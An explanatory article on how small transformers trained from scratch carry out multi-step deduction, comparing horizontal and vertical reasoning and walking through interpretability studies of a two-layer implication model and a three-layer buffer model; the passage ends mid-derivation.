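# How small transformers carry out multi-step deduction: horizontal and vertical reasoning

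## What multi-step deduction asks of a small transformer

Multi-step deduction is reasoning that must draw intermediate conclusions from the given statements to reach the final one. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, can do it. Researchers study how they do it through mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover a trained network's procedure from its internal numbers. Large models are poorly suited to this work because they have billions of parameters and their training text covers so much that a correct answer may come from recall. Several groups have therefore trained very small transformers from scratch (from random initial weights) on artificial puzzles that contain little besides deduction, and then analyzed the trained models' internals.

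One such puzzle has five rules, C→D, A→B, B→C, E→F and D→E, and the task is to decide whether F follows from A. Each letter stands for a statement, and A→B means that if A is true, so is B.

Forward chaining starts from A. The second rule in the list leads from A to B, the third from B to C, the first from C to D, the fifth from D to E and the fourth from E to F. It reaches F in five steps, so the answer is yes. Backward chaining starts from F and looks for a rule that concludes it. The fourth rule derives F from E, the fifth derives E from D, and the search continues through C and B to A. Because the rules are shuffled, one pass through the list is not enough for either method. A forward-chaining solver that reads the list from left to right and tracks only the letter it has reached gets from A to C on the first pass, to E on the second and to F on the third.

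Neither direction has an advantage on a single unbroken chain, but one can when the rules branch. If the list also contains A→X and B→Y, a solver working forward has to choose between rules at A and again at B, and the individual rules don't show which choice leads to F. Working backward from F, it still finds exactly one rule at each step. Trees have this shape because each node has one parent but may have several children, so climbing from leaf to root never involves a choice. When many rules share a conclusion, working forward has the advantage instead.

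A puzzle with the answer no can look almost the same. If D→G replaces D→E, F no longer follows from A, although A still begins a rule and F still ends one. A model can detect the gap by following the chain, but it can also learn to rely on a feature of the training data that happens to correlate with the answer. Researchers call this a statistical shortcut, and much of the work in designing these experiments goes into ruling shortcuts out.

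### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in these puzzles are mostly single letters or node numbers. It turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each position is called the residual stream, because layers add to it and do not overwrite it. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning*, write the update at position *i* in layer *ℓ* as

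$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here *a* is the output of the layer's attention and *m* is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Some of the smallest models have no MLP. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

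Only attention moves information from one position to another. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The query of position *i* and the key of position *j* determine how much *i* takes from *j*:

$$\text{weight}_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of the key vectors and the softmax makes the weights for each *i* add up to one. The head then adds up the values with these weights and writes the result, after one more matrix multiplication, into the residual stream at *i*. The match of query and key thus settles where information comes from, and the value settles what arrives.

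In these models, a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the rule A→B, information can therefore move from the position of A to the position of B, but not back. Only the last position, where the question usually stands, has access to the entire puzzle.

Two attention heads in successive layers are enough to perform one deduction step. They form a circuit called an induction head, though strictly the name refers only to the second head. The circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Without their arrows, the five rules are written as C D A B B C E F D E, and a final A is added as the question. The first-layer head copies the identity of each token into the next position, so the position of the first B also records that A came before it. In the second layer, the query at the final A matches that position,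 and the head copies B from it. The last position now holds B, which is the result of one step of forward chaining.

The next step is harder because both the C of the rule B→C and the second B carry the note "preceded by B". The second B carries it only because it follows the first across the boundary between two rules. The model has to distinguish premises from conclusions, perhaps by their positions in the sequence. Brinkmann and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each tree node one token as the start of an edge and a different one as its end. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, treat the induction head as the special case of a one-step chain and argue that longer chains require more than a stack of induction heads. From the second step on, the model has to look up a result that an earlier layer has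 just computed, rather than a token in the prompt, and that result shares the residual stream with everything else stored there.

### Where the steps happen, and which way they run

Each step of the puzzle needs the result of the previous step, so the five lookups cannot all happen at once. A transformer can carry them out in sequence in two ways. In horizontal reasoning, the steps are spread across output tokens. The model writes B, the B joins the input, and the whole stack of layers processes the longer sequence to produce C. In vertical reasoning, the steps are spread across layers, since a later layer can use whatever an earlier one wrote into the residual stream. The names describe a layout with the tokens in a row and the layers stacked above them.

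Horizontal reasoning reuses the same layers for every written step, so the network's depth doesn't limit the length of the chain. Vertical reasoning writes out no intermediate steps, so the whole chain has to fit within the layers. If the first layer joins the two letters of each rule and every later layer performs one lookup, a model with *L* layers can perform *L* − 1 steps, and the five-rule puzzle takes six layers. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call depth the primary bottleneck for vertical reasoning. A model may still exceed one step per layer by working on several stretches of a chain in parallel and then joining them.

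The vocabulary is recent and has not settled. Wang and colleagues used the term "Vertical Thinking Strategy" for producing an answer in a single pass through the layers, and "Horizontal Thinking Strategy" for a category whose main example is chain of thought, where the model writes out intermediate steps before the answer. The abstract of the published version, *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), refers instead to "direct answering" and chain-of-thought reasoning. Large models motivated the work. The researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading systems at the time, a four-step puzzle of the same type nine times each and asked for only the answer. Three of the 27 replies were correct. All three systems could solve the puzzle with a chain of thought.

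Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) apply the same two adjectives to reasoning in *Deductive Logic in Language Models: Horizontal vs. Vertical Reasoning* (first posted in October 2025 under a different title). They call reasoning horizontal if the model generates the intermediate steps one token after another, and vertical if the inference unfolds across the layers before the first output token appears. Their definition of vertical reasoning is a little wider than that of Wang and colleagues, because it also covers a model that outputs a whole path through a tree, provided that the model has to look ahead internally to pick the path's first node. Pan and colleagues use the terms more common in research on large models, implicit reasoning for the vertical kind and explicit reasoning for the horizontal kind.

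None of these terms has anything to do with the direction of the chain. Forward and backward chaining are much older ideas, and Brinkmann and colleagues took the name "backward chaining" from the literature on symbolic AI, the tradition of programs that manipulate explicit rules. Either direction can go with either place, as the five-rule puzzle shows:

| | Forward chaining, from A | Backward chaining, from F |
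|---|---|---|
| **Horizontal reasoning** | The model writes B, C, D, E, F and then "yes", reading back each letter before it writes the next. | The model writes E, D, C, B, A and then "yes", again reading back each letter. |
| **Vertical reasoning** | The last position holds B after layer 2, C after layer 3, and so on to F after layer 6. The first token written is "yes". | The last position holds E after layer 2, D after layer 3, and so on to A after layer 6. The first token written is "yes". |

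The two questions are easy to confuse, as the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues shows. Its task is to write the path from the root of a tree down to a given leaf, so the output runs forward. But before writing each token, the model works from the leaf towards the root within its layers, using attention heads that Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. Someone who saw only the output would get the direction of the computation wrong.

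### Four ways of looking inside

To place a model in that table, researchers have to look at the residual stream. Two standard tools, the logit lens and the linear probe, show that information is present at some point in the network. To show that the network uses that information, researchers have to intervene, for example with activation patching or causal scrubbing.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix, which is normally applied only to the output of the last layer, to the residual stream after an earlier layer, such as layer 3. The result shows which token would get the highest score if the network stopped there. In the lower left corner of the table, the hoped-for reading at the last position is B after layer 2, then C, then D. The method needs no training and takes seconds, but it detects only what the network stores in the format of its output, and attention changes the format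 of what it copies. In a transformer that Wang and colleagues specify by hand, each layer multiplies the copied token by a different random matrix, and the output stage undoes only the last of these multiplications. The logit lens would return noise for every intermediate result in such a model, although the model stores all of them.

A linear probe avoids this problem because it learns the format. It is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained to predict some fact from the vectors at a chosen position and layer. Brinkmann and colleagues used probes to check whether their model's first layer joins the two ends of each tree edge. They trained on 8,000 examples, tested on another 8,000, and scored the result by F1, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. At the position of an edge's second node, the probe's score for identifying the edge rose from 0.11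 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the position of the first node, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, as expected, because the causal mask hides the second node from that position. These low scores make it unlikely that the probe worked out the edge for itself. Even a perfect score doesn't show that any later layer uses the information, because the residual stream can carry by-products that no later layer depends on.

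Activation patching intervenes in the computation. The researcher runs the model on a clean input with the correct answer *r* and stores the activations, then runs it on a corrupted input with a different answer *r′*, and during this second run replaces one component's activation with the stored one. The measure is the difference in logits,

$$LD(r, r') = \text{Logit}(r) - \text{Logit}(r')$$

and a patch that shifts it towards *r* has hit something that affects the output. In the five-rule puzzle, the corrupted version could have E→G in place of E→F, which turns the answer from yes to no. A six-layer model that chains forward in silence computes B, C, D and E in both versions and goes astray only in layer 6, so patching the attention output of layer 2 at the last position should do nothing and patching that of layer 6 should restore the yes. In a model that chains backward the trouble starts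 at once, in layer 2, because no rule ends in F any more. A patch there should be enough to set the rest of the chain going again. Real models are messier than this, but the example shows how patching can bear on direction as well as on place.

Patching does not reveal what the patched activation stands for. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, make the same complaint about ablations, experiments that replace part of a network's activity and measure the damage: they suit claims about which components matter, and not claims about the information each component processes. Their own method, which the nonprofit laboratory introduced to the alignment community in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), starts from an explicit hypothesis about meaning. Suppose the hypothesis is that after layer 3 the last position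 holds the letter two steps on from the start, and nothing else of importance. Then the vector from any other puzzle in which two steps lead to C ought to serve equally well, however different its remaining rules are. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps at random, wherever the hypothesis permits them, and records how much the model's loss (its average prediction error) suffers. Brinkmann and colleagues express the result as

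$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{scrubbed} - L_{random}}{L_{model} - L_{random}}$$

with the loss of the scrubbed model, of the intact model, and of a model that gives every token the same score. A value of 1, or 100 per cent, means that the swaps did no harm, and 0 means that they left the model no better than a uniform guess.

The percentage depends on the random baseline. Redwood Research sets the zero point at the model's loss when the correct labels are shuffled among its outputs. For a confident model, this loss is higher than that of a uniform guess. If the intact loss is 0.1 and the scrubbed loss is 0.5, recovery is 80 per cent with a uniform-guess loss of 2.1 and 90 per cent with a shuffled-label loss of 4.1. According to the *Causal scrubbing* appendix, the figure can also exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero, and it means little as a fraction. It works well for comparing hypotheses about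 one model but poorly for comparing results between papers.

The method is a demanding test, and the textbook account of induction heads was among the first explanations to do poorly on it. In that account, the key depends on the previous token, and the query and value depend only on the current one. Redwood Research tested it in a two-layer attention-only model trained on ordinary web text, and it recovered 35 per cent of the performance. It reached 86 per cent only after several amendments, including a match on three consecutive tokens instead of one. At least in a model of natural text, then, an attention pattern typical of an induction head is weak evidence that the head does only what the textbook account describes.

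A good score does not prove that a description is correct either. Redwood Research points out that scrubbing cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data, which is a real risk with artificial puzzles. If every solvable puzzle in a dataset has exactly five steps, "two steps on from the start" and "three steps back from the goal" always refer to the same letter, and both descriptions would pass a scrubbing test of one layer. Only the order across layers distinguishes them, because a forward chain reaches C from B, while a backward chain reaches it from D.

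### Why small models, trained from scratch

Even with these tools, large pretrained models are hard to interpret, and not only because of their size. Pan and colleagues report work in which models answering factual questions with two or more steps often went straight from the first item to the answer through a learned association, without representing the link between them. When these direct routes were removed, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. In the puzzles given to small transformers, the letters and node numbers carry no associations from elsewhere. Researchers who generate the training set also control what the model has seen, so they can test it on combinations that never occurred in training, as Wang and colleagues did with pairs of tokens. They know the correct intermediate steps in advance, which gives them something definite to look for at each layer. The networks are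 also small. The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues has 1.2 million parameters and one attention head per layer, so a person can examine the heads one at a time.

Training from scratch also lets researchers save the model at intervals and watch a mechanism form, which they cannot do with a finished model they download. In the studies that Pan and colleagues survey, the ability to chain steps without writing them out often appears abruptly, long after the model has fitted its training examples by memorizing them.

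Each experiment shows only that training can lead a transformer with a particular architecture to a particular procedure on a particular distribution of puzzles. A model trained on one task can devote every layer to it, whereas a language model must learn deduction alongside thousands of other tasks, from rules that are loosely worded and in no fixed format. Artificial data can also allow shortcuts, since the program that generates the puzzles can introduce its own regularities.

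Researchers disagree about how far these findings apply to larger models. Brinkmann and colleagues expect the motifs in their tree model to help explain more complex transformers. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the causal scrubbing post, was more pessimistic in a later comment under it, arguing that interpretability research had never produced very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size and would not do so. This doubt does not extend to toy models, whose explanations can be checked in detail. It does mean that a circuit found in a two-layer network is at most a hypothesis about a large one, and has to be tested there.

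## A two-layer model that writes out a chain of implications

A transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can solve the five-rule puzzle if it writes down its steps. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models*, found this model by training small networks to write out the chain of rules before the answer and looking for the simplest one that could still do it. If the first layer only prepares the rules, the model can do only one internal lookup per token. It therefore has to work through a five-rule chain in its written output, which makes this a clear example of horizontal reasoning.

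### The puzzles

Each problem lists five rules and then, after a vertical bar, a question in the same notation. The letters come from the first 20 capitals, and every character is one token. A positive and a negative example, each with the output the model must produce, look like this:

```
K>F,C>D,B>C,A>B,D>E|A>E     A>B,B>C,C>D,D>E,_>_-1
E>F,C>K,B>C,A>B,D>E|A>F     A>B,B>C,C>K,_>_,_>_-0
```

The output starts from the question's premise and lists the rules in the order they apply. Underscores fill any of the five slots left empty, and the last digit is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the positive example, four rules lead from A to E, and K>F is not used. In the negative example, the chain stops at K because no rule begins with K.

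The program that generates the data always builds a negative example first. It draws seven different letters, *l*<sub>1</sub> to *l*<sub>7</sub>, and links the first six into five rules, from *l*<sub>1</sub>→*l*<sub>2</sub> to *l*<sub>5</sub>→*l*<sub>6</sub>. The question is *l*<sub>1</sub>→*l*<sub>6</sub>. The program then picks one rule at random and breaks the chain by replacing either the rule's premise or its conclusion, with equal probability, with *l*<sub>7</sub>. Finally, it shuffles the rules. In the negative example above, K replaced D in C>D.

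To get a positive example, the program keeps the rules and changes the question. Asking for A>K instead of A>F turns the negative example into a positive one with three steps. Positive and negative examples therefore have the same kinds of rule list, so the list alone doesn't show which kind an example is. The published procedure always makes *l*<sub>7</sub> the new goal, which works only if *l*<sub>7</sub> replaced a conclusion. If it replaced a premise, no rule leads to it, and the question has to end at the last letter before the break.

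Maltoni and Ferrara count the negative examples by multiplying the number of ordered draws of seven letters from 20 by the five rules that can be broken, the two ways to break each rule, and the 5! orders of the list.

$$P^{20}_{7} \cdot 5 \cdot 2 \cdot 5! = 390{,}700{,}800 \cdot 10 \cdot 120 = 468{,}840{,}960{,}000$$

The first factor is 20·19·18·17·16·15·14. The total, about 469 billion, is the number of ways to generate a problem, but some of them produce the same problem. For example, replacing the conclusion of the second rule yields the same set of problems as replacing the premise of the third, with two letters swapped. The ten kinds of break therefore reduce to six, which leaves about 281 billion distinct negative examples, still far too many to memorize from a training set of 3,072.

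These 3,072 examples came from a set of 4,096, half positive and half negative. The other 1,024 were used for validation, and a hash table prevented duplicate problems. The validation problems were therefore new, though they used rules that also appear in training. Twenty letters allow only 380 different rules, and the training set contains 15,360 rules, so each one occurs about 40 times on average. Remembering A>B from an earlier problem doesn't help with one that contains A>G instead, so the model can't succeed by memorizing rules. Still, this test is less strict than that of Wang and colleagues, who kept certain pairs of tokens out of training altogether.

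A few shortcuts can still give the final digit. If one of the question's letters is missing from the rules, the answer must be no, and this happens in two of the ten ways to generate a negative example. Positive examples with the full five steps contain six different letters, while all other problems contain seven. In an earlier version of the dataset, all positive examples had the full length, and a model trained only on the answer learned to count letters. Such shortcuts help little here because Maltoni and Ferrara count an output as correct only if every character is right, including those in the chain.

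### A network stripped to two heads

Maltoni and Ferrara started with NanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact version of the GPT-2 architecture. Their initial model had six layers, eight heads per layer, MLPs and 302,208 parameters. After confirming that it could solve the task, they removed four layers, seven of the eight heads in each remaining layer, and all the MLPs. They also widened the residual stream from 64 to 128 dimensions, because a single head needed the extra width. The reduced model has 144,384 parameters. About nine tenths of them are in eight 128-by-128 attention matrices, and most of the rest are in the embeddings.

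Theoretical results support the choice of two layers. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, a short note from 2024, proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to look up an earlier token and return the token after it. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) shows that two layers with one head each and no feed-forward block are enough for this task, with the first layer using only position and the second only content. The network of Maltoni and Ferrara has the same structure, except that its second layer must also use position.

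### Following one puzzle through the network

Maltoni and Ferrara use the puzzle `C>D,A>B,B>C,E>F,D>E|A>F` as their guiding example. Its five rules form a single chain, and the correct output is `A>B,B>C,C>D,D>E,E>F-1`.

Layer 1 copies letters over fixed distances. In the given rules it copies each premise two places forward, so that the position of B in A>B also holds A. In the output it copies each premise one place forward, onto the > that follows it, and each conclusion one place forward, onto the following comma. To confirm that these links don't depend on the letters, the researchers averaged the attention over many prompts, which removes links that depend on particular letters and leaves those that depend on position.

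Layer 2 then performs the step called rule completion. After the model writes "A>", the > position carries A, and its query matches the B in the given rule A>B, because the key there is also A. The value there is B, so the head copies B and the model writes it. This is an induction head, except that the information in the key comes from two positions back instead of one.

Because the layout is fixed, each premise leads only to its own conclusion, which avoids the confusion an ordinary induction head would have at rule boundaries. The question A>F looks exactly like a rule, so a search for A by content alone could return F as easily as B. The model can exclude the question because it always appears in the same position.

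The model chains rules at the comma. After it writes "A>B,", the vector at the comma encodes B, and an attention head in layer 2 looks for a given rule that begins with B. B occurs twice in the given rules, as the conclusion of A>B and as the premise of B>C, and the head must match the premise. Premises stand at fixed positions, so the position embeddings can mark them. When Maltoni and Ferrara decoded the vectors at those positions, the second-ranked token was a comma, and they suggest that the match depends partly on this comma as well as on the letter. The head then copies B from the premise of B>C, and the model writes B as the start of its next rule.

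This step is odd because the head fetches a letter the comma already has. The search could add the information that a rule starting with B exists. The model needs that information in the broken puzzle, where no rule starts with K and the correct continuation is an underscore. The guiding example never needs an underscore, because its chain fills all five slots.

The first letter and final digit of the output need separate circuits. For the first letter, an attention link copies A from the question to the marker that opens the output, and the model then writes A. For the final digit, another link copies F from the question to the hyphen before the digit. Layer 2 then checks whether F appears among the conclusions in the written chain. It attends directly to the last rule's conclusion and, for each of the four earlier rules, to the comma after the conclusion, where layer 1 has already copied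 that conclusion.

| Position | Letter it carries | Where attention finds a match | Token written next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | A, from the question | No search needed | A |
| > in "A>" | A, from one place back | The conclusion of the given rule A>B | B |
| Comma after "A>B" | B, from one place back | The premise of the given rule B>C | B |
| Final hyphen | F, from the question | The conclusion of the written rule E>F | 1 |

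The model alternates between completion and chaining until the chain ends, and the format determines the punctuation in between. Every new letter comes from a completion step. This is forward chaining in horizontal form, with the same two layers applying each rule. Wang and colleagues also find that two layers suffice for any number of written steps, since the model can reuse the same storage at each new token.

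A single head in layer 2 does all of this. Depending on what its query contains, it completes a rule at the >, looks for the next rule at the comma, or checks the goal at the hyphen. Maltoni and Ferrara present it as a new observation that one head can act as several induction heads if the residual stream is wide enough.

*Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) had already described a related division of labour in a model of nearly the same size. Its transformers had two layers, one head per layer and a width of 128, and were trained to write out the running state of a computation, such as whether the number of ones read so far is odd or even. When the model is about to write state *t*, its first layer attends to the marker that ends the input. The second layer uses the distance to that marker to find the position of input *t* and retrieves it. An MLP, which this model retains,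 combines that input with the previous state. The attention pattern was nearly the same for every input of a given length. A fixed pattern would not work in the implication task, because the next rule can be anywhere in the shuffled list and the model has to find it by its letter.

### Decoding queries, keys and values

The researchers needed a way to read a query before they could claim that it "contains A". The logit lens works unusually well on this model's residual stream, because the network is shallow and uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute output scores from its final vectors. But the lens isn't suited to queries, keys and values, because the attention matrices have mapped them into a different space.

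Maltoni and Ferrara therefore map the vectors back first. They take one of the three matrices, *W*, and split it by singular value decomposition:

$$W = U\Sigma V^{T}$$

The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, from largest to smallest. Each says how strongly *W* responds to one direction of its input. The researchers keep the *k* largest, with *k* chosen so that their share of the total,

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{128}\sigma_i},$$

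reaches a set threshold. Then they invert only this part of the matrix:

$$W_k^{+} = V_k\Sigma_k^{+}U_k^{T}$$

where Σ<sub>k</sub><sup>+</sup> contains the reciprocals of the singular values kept. Multiplying a query by this truncated pseudoinverse returns it to the space of the residual stream, and the logit lens then ranks the tokens. For the link that completes A>B, the query decodes to A, the key to A and the value to B.

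The truncation is essential. With a single head the matrices are square and typically invertible, so the full inverse would simply return the original vector, and the query, key and value taken from one position would all decode to the same letters. If *x* is the vector that enters the matrix, the truncated version gives

$$W_k^{+}Wx = V_kV_k^{T}x,$$

which is *x* without the directions to which *W* responds weakly. The method is best thought of as a filter on the residual stream, and everything it adds to the ordinary logit lens depends on where the cut falls.

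Maltoni and Ferrara set that threshold by experience. For the query and value matrices, values between 0.75 and 0.85 worked best and reduced 128 dimensions to about 50. The key matrix needed 0.95 to 0.99, which left about 110 dimensions and so filtered out little. They call for an automatic way to choose the threshold. This would help, because a threshold chosen to produce readable letters may favour the letters a researcher expects to find.

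Another limit is that the strength of a link depends on how well a query matches a key, and so on two matrices at once. Even when the letter A is prominent in both vectors, much of their match may come from position or punctuation, and decoding each vector separately can't rule that out. The readings also sometimes fail to rank the expected letter first. At the final hyphen, F ranks only third after layer 1, although the account requires it there.

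Maltoni and Ferrara report the same behaviour in other positive and negative examples. They also report that other models that learned the task work in largely the same way, with minor variations.

### How the circuit forms

The model improves in steps during training. In the run that Maltoni and Ferrara analyzed most closely, the share of fully correct outputs stayed near zero at first, jumped to 20 per cent around epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), rose to 60 per cent around epoch 50, and reached nearly 100 per cent around epoch 65. Other runs were similar, with plateaus at 20 to 30 per cent and at 60 to 80 per cent.

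The researchers saved the model at both jumps and examined its internals. At epoch 30, early versions of the completion and chaining circuits were present, but they worked well only for the first rules of the chain. Maltoni and Ferrara guess that the model had not yet organized its positional information because later slots are often empty in the training data. The procedure for generating negative examples fills the first output slot with a rule 90% of the time, the third 50% and the fifth only 10%, so the model gets much less practice at the end of a chain than at the beginning.

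At epoch 50, the model wrote every chain correctly, but the final digit was right in only 54.7 per cent of cases, little better than chance. The links that search the written conclusions for F had not formed. At this second plateau, the model can therefore carry out the whole deduction but can't yet determine whether it reached the goal. This may be partly because the digit is one character among more than twenty, so it contributes little to the training signal.

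Such sudden jumps are common in small transformers. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) finds that a model stuck on a plateau has typically learned part of the solution, and that progress resumes as it learns where to attend. For a simpler copying task, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the whole mechanism to three effective parameters and proves bounds on how long each takes to emerge as the context grows. Learning the implication task has two visible stages, because one lookup circuit can be complete while another in the same head is still missing.

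Only about 20 per cent of the small model's runs, which used different training sets and random starting weights, converged within 250 epochs, compared with 80 per cent for the full NanoGPT architecture. Maltoni and Ferrara consider the success rate beside the point, since they wanted to explain models that had learned the task. That is reasonable, but it limits the finding. Two attention heads can carry out the procedure, but ordinary training usually fails to produce it within 250 epochs. We also can't infer from the small network's circuit how the larger network, which learns much more reliably, solves the same puzzles.

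### How far the evidence goes

Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that training with a chain of thought leads the model to use rule-based inference rather than statistical shortcuts. The model's accuracy on new problems supports this conclusion, because guessing would not get whole chains right. Their account of the circuit, however, rests on observation alone. They describe their techniques as passive. They read attention weights and decoded vectors but never changed one to see what would happen.

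Such readings show where a letter can be decoded, but not whether the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a successful intervention doesn't prove that the mechanism found is the only one.

A pattern that can be read from a model's internal vectors may or may not contribute to its answers. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) examined models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. Earlier research on one of these models, Coconut, had found that its vectors seem to track several paths through a graph at once, and had interpreted this as a search. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model trained without the feedback loop that was supposed to carry out the search. Removing the hidden vectors altogether lowered Coconut's accuracy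 on the graph task only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent.

Those models started from GPT-2 small, which has far more components that could provide an alternative route than a network with two heads. For rule completion, the two-head architecture rules out most alternatives. Only attention can bring B to the position of the >. In layer 1, the query there depends only on the character > and its place in the sequence, so it can't pick out the rule that begins with A. The selection therefore has to happen in layer 2, where the strong link to the B of A>B probably brings B to the >.

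The evidence for rule chaining is less secure. After layer 1, the logit lens already ranks B first at the comma, so the network would write B even if it stopped there. The search in layer 2 may confirm that a rule starts with B, as suggested above, or it may contribute very little. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested a similar question in a two-layer model trained on a different task. It held the attention patterns and values of layer 2 fixed and removed the direct contribution of layer 1 to the output. Accuracy dropped by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent, so layer 2 supplied the answer in that model. The same experiment at the commas of the implication model would show which layer supplies the B.

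Activation patching could test rule completion just as directly. One run would use the guiding puzzle, and a second would use a copy whose question is D>F. The first > of the output is at the same position in both runs, but it carries A in the first and D in the second. The test would replace its vector after layer 1 in the first run with the one from the second. If the account is right, the model should then write E, the conclusion of D>E, instead of B.

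Another check, which needs no intervention, is to look for the characteristic links in the unsuccessful runs. If networks that never learned the task also have them, the links explain little. The checkpoints already suggest that the links develop as the network learns the task, since those for the final decision were absent at epoch 50, when accuracy on the final digit was close to chance.

Even if every link passes these tests, the task is simpler than deduction in general. No letter begins two rules, so the forward chain never branches and the model never has to choose between rules. The goal of a positive example is always the end of its chain, so the model doesn't have to stop early either. It writes down whatever follows from A until the rules run out, and uses F only for the last digit. Backward chaining would work equally well on these puzzles. The model chains forward because its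 training outputs do, so the experiment can't show which direction a model would learn if those outputs didn't prescribe one.

The rigid syntax helps as much as the missing branches. There are always five rules, every letter is one character long, and premises and conclusions never change places. A model with learned position embeddings can therefore treat "premise of a given rule" as a short list of positions. In ordinary text, it would have to work out from the words which part of a sentence is the condition and which is the consequence. Maltoni and Ferrara expect induction heads to matter in ordinary text too, because these heads can match similar items as well as identical ones. This experiment involves only identical matches.

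*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that a good interpretation should predict how a model responds to new kinds of input, and that correlations can be enough for this without interventions, as they are in many other sciences. The account of the implication circuit is easy to test by that standard because it makes definite predictions. If the question asks for a letter in the middle of a chain, the model should write the chain to its end and still answer yes, since the final check covers every written conclusion. If the list contains both A>B and A>G, the > after A should match two keys equally well. The model would then have no basis for preferring the rule that leads to the goal, because in this account the letter F doesn't reach that position.

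## A three-layer model that takes two steps before it answers

Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to take two steps before it answers, without writing out the intermediate result. The model has to keep the first result in its vectors, pick it out again and search with it. A model that writes out its chain needs to store each result only briefly, because the result becomes a token and the next lookup starts from there. Wang and colleagues attribute the three-layer model's success to each layer writing what it retrieves in its own format, which lets several results share one vector while later layers can still tell them apart.

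### A puzzle without a goal

Each puzzle has 13 tokens, which form six pairs and a start token. A pair such as A B means that A leads to B, and the answer is the token a fixed number of steps on from the start. With letters in place of the original numbers, a two-step puzzle could look like this:

```
B C   E F   A B   D E   C D   F G   A
```

A leads to B and B leads to C, so the model must produce C as its next token. The pair C D would extend the chain, but the model has to stop after two steps. Unlike the implication puzzles of Maltoni and Ferrara, this one has no stated goal, so backward chaining has no starting point.

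Wang and colleagues trained the model on 200,000 such sequences, none of which contained the pairs used in the test puzzles. The model solved every test puzzle whose tokens had all appeared in training, and more than 82 per cent of those with a new token. A random pick from the seven letters above would be right about 14 per cent of the time.

### Several results in one vector

The model's residual stream has 400 dimensions, and its queries, keys and values have 64. Attention copies a vector *x* in layer *ℓ* by multiplying it by the layer's value and output matrices. If *V<sub>ℓ</sub>* stands for the product of these two matrices, the receiving position gains *xV<sub>ℓ</sub>*. (Vectors are rows here, and the MLPs are left out.)

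Layer 1 joins the two halves of each pair. The position of B in the pair A B receives a copy of A and then holds

$$b + aV_1$$

where *a* and *b* are the embeddings of the two tokens. The attention in this layer depends almost entirely on position. When the researchers recomputed it from the positional information, the pattern hardly changed. Layer 1 can therefore join A to B without also joining the end of one pair to the start of the next.

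The position now stores B in its original format and A in the format of *V*<sub>1</sub>. Wang and colleagues call each such format a buffer. Because the values have 64 dimensions, *V*<sub>1</sub> can write into only a 64-dimensional part of the 400-dimensional vector. Another layer's matrix can write into a different part.

Buffers are useful only if a later layer can read one without picking up the others. A lemma gives the conditions for this in an idealized case. Suppose that two vectors each store *n* tokens, every token through its own matrix:

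$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i W_i, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i W_i$$

All entries of the tokens and matrices are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*, where *d* is the width of the residual stream. Then

$$xW_i^{T} = a_i + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{d}}\right), \qquad xW_i^{T}W_j\,y^{T} = a_i b_j^{T} + O\!\left(\tfrac{n}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The first formula means that multiplying by the transpose of *W<sub>i</sub>* recovers the token stored through *W<sub>i</sub>*. The transpose of a large random matrix nearly undoes that matrix, but turns anything stored through another matrix into noise. The second formula means that a model can compare a token in one buffer of *x* with a token in another buffer of *y*, which an attention head has to do.

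The error in the first formula applies to each coordinate. A token's coordinates are only about 1/√*d* in size, so the recovered vector still looks noisy. But its inner product with the right token is close to 1, and the noise changes that product by only about √(*n*/*d*). With three tokens in 400 dimensions, that change is about 0.09, ignoring constant factors. The error in comparing two buffers is larger, about 0.15, and grows in proportion to the number of stored tokens, so a model's width limits how much it can keep in one vector.

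### From A to B to C

At the start of layer 2, the last position holds *a*, the start token. It has to find the position that stores A in the first buffer. If *M<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix in layer *ℓ*, the score for that match is

$$a\,M_2\,(aV_1)^{T} = a\,\bigl(M_2V_1^{T}\bigr)\,a^{T}$$

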